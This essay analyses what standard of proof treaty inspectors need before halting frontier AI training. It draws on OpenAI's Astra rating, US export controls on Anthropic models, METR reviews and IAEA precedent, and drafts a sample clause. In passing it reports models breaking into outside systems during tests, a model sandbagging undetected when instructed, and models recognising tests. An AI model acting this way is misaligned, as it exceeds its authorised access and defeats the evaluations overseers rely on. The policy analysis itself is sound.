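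OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm during development. This applies even if the company never intends to release the model. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because development can resume once the condition is met, the rating does not ban the model. The framework does not specify how sure anyone must be before applying the rating. An internal group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

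OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The two-week pause came after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber test. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

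OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company could resume training even as it became surer of the danger, because it had improved the security around the run.

### How certain was the Critical rating?

OpenAI had good evidence by September. Astra had built a complete attack on a hardened web browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but none of the "Elite" ones.

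A judge who had to be fully convinced might ask whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's reading seems reasonable, since a model that can defeat well-defended software can probably defeat other software. But this is an inference from partial successes, and a strict rule could have ruled it out.

OpenAI announced its firm finding more than three weeks after its first warning. If it had waited until then to tighten its security, it would have kept working on the model without some of the extra protection.

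### When nobody can prove danger or safety

The evidence about misalignment is much weaker than the evidence about hacking. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic believed. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

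Suppose an international body had to decide on that record. Training would continue if inspectors had to prove that the models were dangerous, even on a balance of probabilities, but it would stop if Anthropic had to prove with confidence that they were safe. The result would depend on who had the burden of proof, even though everyone had read the same evidence and agreed that the risk was probably low.

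Such assessments are also hard to judge because they state probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unknown and pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm if they did. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the chance that such a misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.8 per cent. If the phrases mean 10 and 55 per cent, the chance is 4.5 per cent, more than five times as high. These percentages are invented, but both pairs fit the report's wording, so an inspector could not tell whether the report met a numerical standard.

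*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this problem is general. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. If a treaty required a high standard of proof today, hardly any finding on this subject, whether of danger or of safety, could meet it.

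### A withdrawal without a published standard

The US government acted much faster in June 2026. On the 12th, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. The government lifted it nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026).

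*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days after Fable's release, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that people might be able to get around the model's guardrails. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, then imposed the controls. Amazon's warning is more credible because it had invested in Anthropic and so had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

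That may have been enough to justify a short withdrawal, if attackers could have done serious damage in the meantime. But the government does not appear to have published a standard of proof for its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials thought a serious attack was likely or merely possible. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented". Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration's framework for AI models was still secret four months later.

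The officials were worried about weak guardrails, which are a hazard. But a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Within two days, the government had gone from warning about a model to accusing its developer.

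### The case for a higher standard

A halt is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running it. Even so, OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning. This suggests that a developer can bear a partial halt of a few weeks, but it is little evidence of what stopping everything for a year would cost.

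A halt could also shift power between rivals. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its tests, and it later measured narrower gaps. A six-month halt could therefore erase a leading developer's whole advantage. If the same threshold applies to everyone, rivals could catch up with the halted developer but would have to stop at the same point. The serious danger comes from developers who are outside the agreement or who cheat. Better detection of cheating would help more than a higher standard of proof, which would reduce the number of halts but would not make any particular halt less damaging to the developer that obeys it.

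The June episode also shows why people worry about pretexts. The Pentagon had its own ban on Mythos, which it affirmed in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety order is really about safety when the government is already in dispute with the company, and the suspicion would be much stronger between rival states.

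A high standard of proof protects against pretexts only if others can check the evidence. Officials who want to harm a competitor can claim to be "fully convinced" as easily as they can claim to have reasonable grounds for suspicion. It is harder to fake a test that neutral experts can repeat, or a written explanation that the developer can answer.

Developers seem to want governments to meet a stricter standard than they have used themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that a draft bill from Anthropic would set an "enormously high bar" for the US executive branch to block AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. A stricter standard for governments is defensible because a company has no motive to halt itself on a pretext and can reverse its own precautions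 at once. But a company also has a strong motive not to halt. The same critic noted that Anthropic's current policy drops its earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

People will probably read a halt as an accusation if officials talk about recklessness, but the Astra rating suggests that they won't necessarily do so otherwise. OpenAI announced the Critical rating itself, and on the day it released the model, it claimed to have surpassed Anthropic's best. The rating does not seem to have embarrassed the company. A finding by foreign inspectors would be less welcome than one a developer announces itself, but the stigma would come mostly from what the inspectors wrote about the developer's conduct.

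### The case for a lower standard

A finding that triggers a halt is about an AI system, so nobody needs protection from a false accusation. The burden a halt imposes may still justify requiring stronger proof, as in the American cases on confinement in hospital.

The harm from a missed hazard may be irreversible. If thieves copy a model, for example, nobody can recall it. Harm can also occur before a developer releases a model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. None of these cases came near a catastrophe.

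Halting one developer may not prevent such harm, because attackers may use another model. Cody points out that comparable abilities remained available elsewhere while Anthropic's models were offline in June.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues had relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

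In *Corfu Channel* the ICJ responded to a similar imbalance by allowing more inference, without lowering the standard of proof. Inspectors could do the same and also demand confidential access. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it. If inspectors could infer a dangerous ability only when no other inference was reasonable, they could not make a finding on such evidence even after seeing all of it.

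Tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework treats any single set of results as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to in experiments, which does not show that it does so unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem.

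Tests can also overstate ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor. The simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking have no active defenders, so a model that can break into one might still fail against a well-guarded real network.

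Inspectors should account for testing errors in their estimate of danger, not in the standard of proof. If they know that their tests miss a third of dangerous models, they should treat a negative result as weaker evidence of safety. Lowering the standard as well would count the errors twice, just as raising the standard for genocide because it is rare counts its rarity twice.

Test errors do affect which thresholds inspectors can realistically prove a model has crossed. A working attack on a browser is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can attack browsers, so inspectors can at least meet a demanding standard for hacking abilities. Nobody will let a model finish making a biological weapon to see whether it can, so inspectors have to rely on substitutes, such as how well it solves laboratory problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report,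 notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have become saturated, meaning they are now too easy to measure further progress. A high standard would therefore allow halts for the abilities that are easiest to demonstrate, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

### A short halt first, and blame later

A compromise would let inspectors order a short halt on fairly weak evidence but require strong evidence before they blame anyone. OpenAI uses an extreme version of the first part internally. If its monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to investigate and are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alarm is false. This reverses the ICJ's approach, which requires conclusive evidence to find against a state. The reversal makes sense for a pause that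 affects one task and that staff can end as soon as they understand what happened.

The same rule would be far too loose for a whole training run. Given how little anyone can measure, inspectors could almost always say they cannot rule out a catastrophe, and could keep renewing the halt on that ground. OpenAI's announcement in August rested on strong test results and expert assessments specific to Astra. A short halt should likewise require some positive evidence about the particular system, even if that evidence leaves the chance that the system has crossed the threshold below 50%.

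The height of the threshold matters too, because developers set an early warning threshold below the level at which they expect serious danger, which already provides a margin of safety. Letting inspectors halt training whenever a model had plausibly crossed such a threshold would add a second margin. METR's review of Anthropic's July models shows that the likely result is a halt when both the developer and its reviewer think the risk of catastrophe is low. A weak suspicion about an early warning threshold might justify more testing or tighter security, but not a halt.

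A low standard of proof could also discourage developers from testing, because a worrying result would give inspectors grounds to stop them. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this by treating a model as possibly dangerous until someone had shown it was far enough below the threshold, so a developer would gain nothing by skipping the tests. An agreement could use the same rule for requiring safeguards, and treat a refusal to test as a reason for a short halt.

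OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding, which suggests that a halt of a month or two could give inspectors time to learn a lot, at least about hacking. To extend the halt, they should have to show that the system had more likely than not crossed the threshold. Otherwise they could renew it indefinitely on the same suspicion, which would encourage both pretexts and disobedience. For biological weapons, where tests may never settle the matter, even that standard could be too demanding, and an agreement might need to accept a lower one.

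A firm finding should not make the halt permanent. Further testing will not make a real dangerous ability disappear, so a developer needs another way to resume. OpenAI's large training run restarted when its security met new requirements, and inspectors could ask other developers for similar proof that their security is adequate.

A high standard of proof is easier to justify for assigning blame than for ordering a halt. Once a halt is in place, waiting for stronger evidence of wrongdoing adds little danger, so missing a breach does less harm than missing a hazard. A false accusation could also damage a developer's reputation and lead a government to leave the agreement.

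Anthropic's search for incidents shows how easily inspectors could make that mistake. In July, after searching about 141,000 test records, the company reported three cases in which its models had accessed outside systems. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case while collecting material for METR. An inspector who had found it first might have suspected a cover-up, but an incomplete search explains the omission at least as well. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Inspectors could easily have proved that the July report was incomplete, but an accusation of concealment should have required clear and convincing evidence that the company knew about the fourth case.

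The two decisions would be harder to keep apart in public. The official who complained of recklessness in June did not have to prove it, because the export controls were already in force. Inspectors could avoid making unproven accusations by describing only the system when they order a halt, and leaving any comment on the developer's conduct to a separate proceeding where the developer can respond.

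## Writing the standard of proof into a treaty clause

A treaty could let inspectors halt AI training without stating how sure they must be. If a dispute over a halt reached the ICJ, the judges would have to choose a standard of proof themselves, and they might require "fully conclusive" evidence.

The judges would be most likely to demand fully conclusive evidence if one state accused another of secretly training a forbidden system. The 2007 formula covers "charges of exceptional gravity" in general, and an AI treaty may describe violations in the gravest terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its preamble warns that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people".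 The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is meant to produce superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove what the developer intended. At the ICJ, this presumption could make the accuser's case harder. It treats an oversized training run as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity, and the judges might therefore demand fully conclusive evidence that the run took place.

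The Court would probably require only "sufficient" evidence for a lesser charge, such as filing a list of computer chips late or failing to investigate a report, as in the 2024 case against Russia. Even for grave charges, the Court is hard to predict, as its 2005 judgment against Uganda showed.

If the halted state sued, the case would be about whether the inspectors had proper grounds, and nobody would be accused of endangering the world. But if the treaty didn't set a standard of proof, the states that enforced the halt could still be hurt. Like the United States in *Oil Platforms*, a state that cut off chip exports to enforce the halt might have to justify its own conduct. It would then have to prove that the halted system was dangerous, and it would learn the standard of proof only from the judgment.

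States can probably prevent this by naming a standard. The Court's texts do not set one, so a treaty that did would not conflict with them. Myanmar's objection that the standard is a matter for the Court's rules of evidence would be much weaker against such a treaty. Some judges might still resent being told how to assess evidence. Drafters can reduce this risk by making the required probability part of the condition for a halt. If a treaty permits a halt whenever the evidence shows a one in five chance of danger, judges who insist on being fully convinced would only need to be convinced that the evidence showed that chance.

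### Nuclear inspectors who cannot rule out diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Paragraph 19 of its model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows the Agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, to report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

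A finding of non-compliance under the Agency's Statute is an accusation. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report the non-compliance to the director general, who sends the report to the Board, which makes a formal finding. The Board must then inform the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The centre counted only six such cases up to 2022. In 1993 the Board made both findings about North Korea, which had refused to let inspectors visit two suspected sites.

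One finding can also be true without the other. If a fire destroyed a state's records, inspectors might be unable to verify anything, even though the state had diverted nothing. The Agency's staff make similar findings that assign no blame in their annual reviews. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), they stated that they could no longer conclude that all nuclear material in one unnamed state remained in peaceful use.

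An AI treaty should avoid a weakness of the nuclear model, which is that states have argued for years about what inspectors are supposed to verify. When the IAEA reported that it could not give "credible assurance" that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material, it used a footnote to defend its authority to look for such material. It later expanded that footnote, as Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) notes. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how some member states challenged that authority.

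An inability to verify can also last many years. Iran agreed in 2007 to a plan for resolving the Agency's questions, and by June 2008 the director general saw "one remaining major" issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). An IAEA report (2023) says that in November 2022 the Board again pressed Iran over unresolved questions and called action on them "essential and urgent".

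A rule like paragraph 19 would work better for AI chips than for AI abilities. Inspectors can count chips, and if a register lists 10,000 but they find 9,000, they are in much the same position as nuclear inspectors who can't account for some plutonium. But nobody can currently verify that a powerful model has no dangerous ability, so if inspectors could halt training just because they couldn't verify this, they could halt every advanced model.

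### What the AI proposals leave open

Scher and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by limiting computation. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and requires advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Computation is easier to measure, and a numerical cap leaves less room for dispute.

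A cap cannot remove the need for judgment, though. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that large training runs are not the only source of rapid gains in ability, so the draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to detect this research through interviews and whistleblowers. They could also pause an approved run because of abilities the system turned out to have.

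*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the main alternative, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would use a computation threshold only to select models for closer examination by national AI safety institutes. The table shows the conditions for the main decisions in both proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Pause a training run | Monitoring "indicates worrisome" abilities or behaviour |
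| Scher and colleagues | Inspect a suspected site | "Credible information" |
| Scher and colleagues | Find a violation | The governing council "determines" that there was one |
| Scher and colleagues | Sabotage or attack AI facilities | "Credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Let development continue | Institutes are "convinced" that the risk is not unacceptable |
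| Scholefield and colleagues | Pause development | Institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable |

Neither proposal specifies how likely the danger or the violation must be. The phrase "credible evidence" comes closest to a standard of proof, but a claim can be improbable even when the evidence for it is credible.

The MIRI draft sets one of its loosest conditions on its most drastic measure, the use of force. A state may act against a project that aims at superintelligence, and the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits has this aim. Credible evidence of a large training run could therefore be enough to justify an air strike, although force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the council reviews it afterwards. The ICJ would be much stricter. In *Oil Platforms* it required proof of an armed attack, and it would probably not accept a training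 run as one.

The draft's pause order has no time limit and lasts until the technical body "deems it safe" to continue. *Article IV*, from a sister version of the draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets no time limit on a pause, though a separate paragraph lets states appeal against excessive delays. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Since the council acts by consensus, each could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The standard of proof matters little if the accused has a veto, and a frustrated rival would still have the option of using force.

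The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a different gap. It does not cover cases where an institute is neither convinced that a model is acceptable nor able to determine that it is unacceptable. METR was in roughly this position when it reviewed Anthropic's models, and other reviewers probably will be too. The Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, described a pause "when AI safety institutes determine" that the risks have become unacceptable. On that reading, training continues in cases of doubt, but the requirement to be "convinced" suggests that it stops. The treaty also has no procedure for a dispute between two institutes.

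These gaps will matter more if governments agree to limit AI capabilities directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, supports the idea but asks how anyone would measure the limits and who would monitor them.

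### A sample clause

The following clause would fill these gaps. Its numbers are suggestions that governments would have to negotiate. The Technical Body is a panel of nine experts from different countries.

> 1. **Ability.** The Technical Body decides whether a system can do anything listed in Annex A, given the tools and help that a skilled user could obtain. It does not decide whether anyone is to blame.
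> 2. **Provisional halt.** Five members may halt a system's training for up to 45 days if evidence about that system shows at least a one in five chance that it has a listed ability.
> 3. **Extension.** Six members may extend the halt by up to 90 days at a time if they find that the system more likely than not has a listed ability. For an ability that nobody can safely test directly, Annex A may set a lower figure, but not below one in three.
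> 4. **Breach.** A separate panel decides whether a state or developer broke this Agreement. It must hear the accused first, and it may find a breach only on clear and convincing evidence. A halt is not evidence of a breach.
> 5. **Burden.** The Technical Body must establish the grounds for every halt and extension. After an extension, the developer may resume training once it shows that its safeguards more likely than not meet Annex B.
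> 6. **Refused access.** The Technical Body may halt a system's training if a state or developer refuses access that this Agreement requires and the Technical Body therefore cannot verify whether the system has a listed ability or is still in training. The halt may last until 30 days after the Technical Body receives access. The refusal does not prove that the system has the ability.
> 7. **Expiry.** A halt ends on its last day unless the Technical Body has extended it. A second provisional halt of the same system requires new evidence.
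> 8. **Review.** A state or developer may ask an independent panel to lift a halt, and the panel must rule within 14 days. Any court that hears a dispute applies the standards in this Article, however grave the claim. The parties review the figures every two years.

**The fact to be proved.** Annex A should define abilities by tests. It could require successful attacks on three out of five named systems, rather than use a vague word like the "many" in OpenAI's definition of a Critical model. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to start from results that would clearly persuade policymakers and work back to practical tests. One example is a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory.

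**The provisional halt.** A one in five threshold implies that a missed hazard is four times as bad as a needless halt. That is a cautious ratio for a possible catastrophe. But the Technical Body also needs evidence about the particular system, so it cannot halt every new model. The 45-day limit is nearly three weeks longer than OpenAI needed to reach a firm finding about Astra.

By the time a halt comes up for extension, the inspectors have had time to run better tests, so suspicion alone should no longer be enough. The clause sets a lower figure for abilities that nobody can safely test, such as making a biological weapon, so that the developer does not win just because testing is difficult. Because an extension needs six votes out of nine, a panel split five to four cannot keep training halted for months.

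The **breach finding** requires clear and convincing evidence, a probability of about 75 per cent, which is well below "fully conclusive" evidence. A separate panel makes the finding because the inspectors who ordered a halt may want to justify it by finding someone at fault.

**The burden of proof.** Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether policymakers should have to prove danger or developers should have to prove safety. The clause divides the burden. A developer does not have to prove that its model is harmless, which nobody can do at present. But once the inspectors establish that the model has a dangerous ability, the developer must show that it can contain that ability. Annex B should therefore list specific protections, such as controls against theft, rather than a general requirement of safety. Nuclear regulators can demand numbers because reactors are better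 understood than AI models. The American regulator's goal, for example, is a chance of less than one in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core is damaged.

The clause specifies in advance how to treat a refusal of access, because the ICJ treated a state's control of the evidence differently in *Corfu Channel* and in Bosnia's case. It borrows from paragraph 19 but applies only if the refusal is the reason inspectors cannot verify something, so they can't use it merely because their tests are poor. A developer can end such a halt by granting access. To make that easier, Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training data under supervision, with a log of what they read and protections against copying.

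**Expiry.** In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined several major arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Everyone can tell when a fixed time limit has run out, but Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse may spend the time preparing to expand. This is a serious problem for a treaty lasting years but a smaller one for a 45-day halt. In the MIRI draft, emergency changes to the thresholds already lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

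The sentence about courts is meant to stop the ICJ from raising the standard of proof because a claim is grave. Two years between reviews may be too long. Fauchet expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two because AI changes so quickly.

### An imagined case

Suppose a developer called Larkspur is training a model called Heron, and Annex A lists the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. Past tests suggest that one in ten models of Heron's size has this ability. In a routine test, Heron breaks into a simulated network, a result that is four times as likely if it has the ability as if it does not. This raises the odds that Heron has the ability from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The Technical Body orders a 45-day halt. It could not have done so if it had to find that Heron more likely than not had the ability, let alone if it had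 to be fully convinced.

Larkspur stops the run but refuses to open a data centre that also serves its country's armed forces. The inspectors cannot check whether a copy of Heron is still training there, so they may keep the halt in force until 30 days after they get in. They leave their estimate of Heron's ability at 31 per cent, because military secrecy is enough to explain the refusal. On day 20 the government lets them read the usage logs on site, and they find no sign of training.

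By day 40 the inspectors have tested Heron against a network with human defenders. Heron succeeds, which is six times as likely if it has the ability than if it does not. The odds rise to 24 to 9, or about 73 per cent, and the Technical Body extends the halt. If the new test had been too similar to the old one, the result might have been only twice as likely. The probability would then have been 47 per cent, and the halt would have ended on day 50. Larkspur spends two months improving its security, shows that it meets Annex B, and resumes training, although Heron is as capable as before.

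During the halt, the inspectors discover that Larkspur left an alarming test result out of an earlier report. The breach panel has clear proof that the report was incomplete, so it finds a reporting breach. It does not accuse the company of concealment, because it puts the chance that Larkspur hid the result deliberately at 65 per cent.

A rival government then sues Larkspur's government at the ICJ for organising a cover-up. The judges apply the clear and convincing standard, and the claim fails unless the rival has better evidence than the panel did. Without the clause, the judges might have demanded fully conclusive evidence of the cover-up, and of the incomplete report too if they saw it as part of the same grave charge. If Larkspur's government had instead sued over the halt, the Court would have asked whether the evidence at the time showed a one in five chance. A later discovery that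 Heron was harmless would not have made the halt unlawful.

### Objections to the clause

**Percentages are easier to check than verbal standards, even though they suggest a precision that nobody has.** No inspector can tell a 19 per cent chance from 21 per cent, and the figure of one in ten for models like Heron would be partly a guess. Inspectors would face the same borderline cases under a verbal standard such as "substantial chance", and readers would find it harder to see what they had assumed. Percentages can also be compared with later findings. If the Technical Body halts systems that it thinks are 30 per cent likely to have an ability, about three in ten should turn out to have it. This check would be slow, because after only ten such halts any result from one to five would be unsurprising. The Technical Body should publish a range and its reasons with each estimate, and order a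 halt only if its best estimate reaches the threshold.

**Verbal standards drift.** New panel members may apply "clear and convincing" differently from their predecessors, much as the ICJ kept its test for genocidal intent in 2026 but seems to have applied it more flexibly. The treaty could include a few worked cases, like Heron's, to show what each standard requires. Numerical standards limit the drift but cannot prevent it, since inspectors who want a halt can always raise their estimate from 15 to 20 per cent, so the independent panel has to be able to examine the estimate as well as the procedure.

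A low standard of proof invites abuse, because a government might supply misleading evidence to stop a rival's training. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 45-day halt would use up about a fifth of that lead if the Chinese developers kept working. The rule against a second halt without new evidence prevents a rival from repeating the same accusation, but not from making new ones. Governments could also limit the number of halts that one state may request in a year. The MIRI draft has a similar limit of 20 surprise inspections per country. A higher threshold would also stop some abuse, but it would miss more real hazards.

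**The most serious difficulty is that states may refuse to sign.** The United States and China might both reject a clause that lets a panel of experts stop their leading companies on a one in five chance. Finke argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and that they will want a way out of an AI agreement if their view of the risks changes. He recommends letting them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice and obliges a departing state to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

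If the treaty left the standard out, governments would have to argue about it later, with a training run already halted and a particular company losing money. Negotiators may still be tempted to omit it, because each government could then tell its parliament that the treaty means what it wants, which might secure more signatures. If governments won't accept a threshold of one in five, it would be better to agree on one in three or begin with a shorter halt. Governments could also accept the clause but refuse to let the ICJ hear disputes about it, as China and the United States did with the Genocide Convention. The standards would then bind only the treaty's own panels, which would make most of the decisions anyway.
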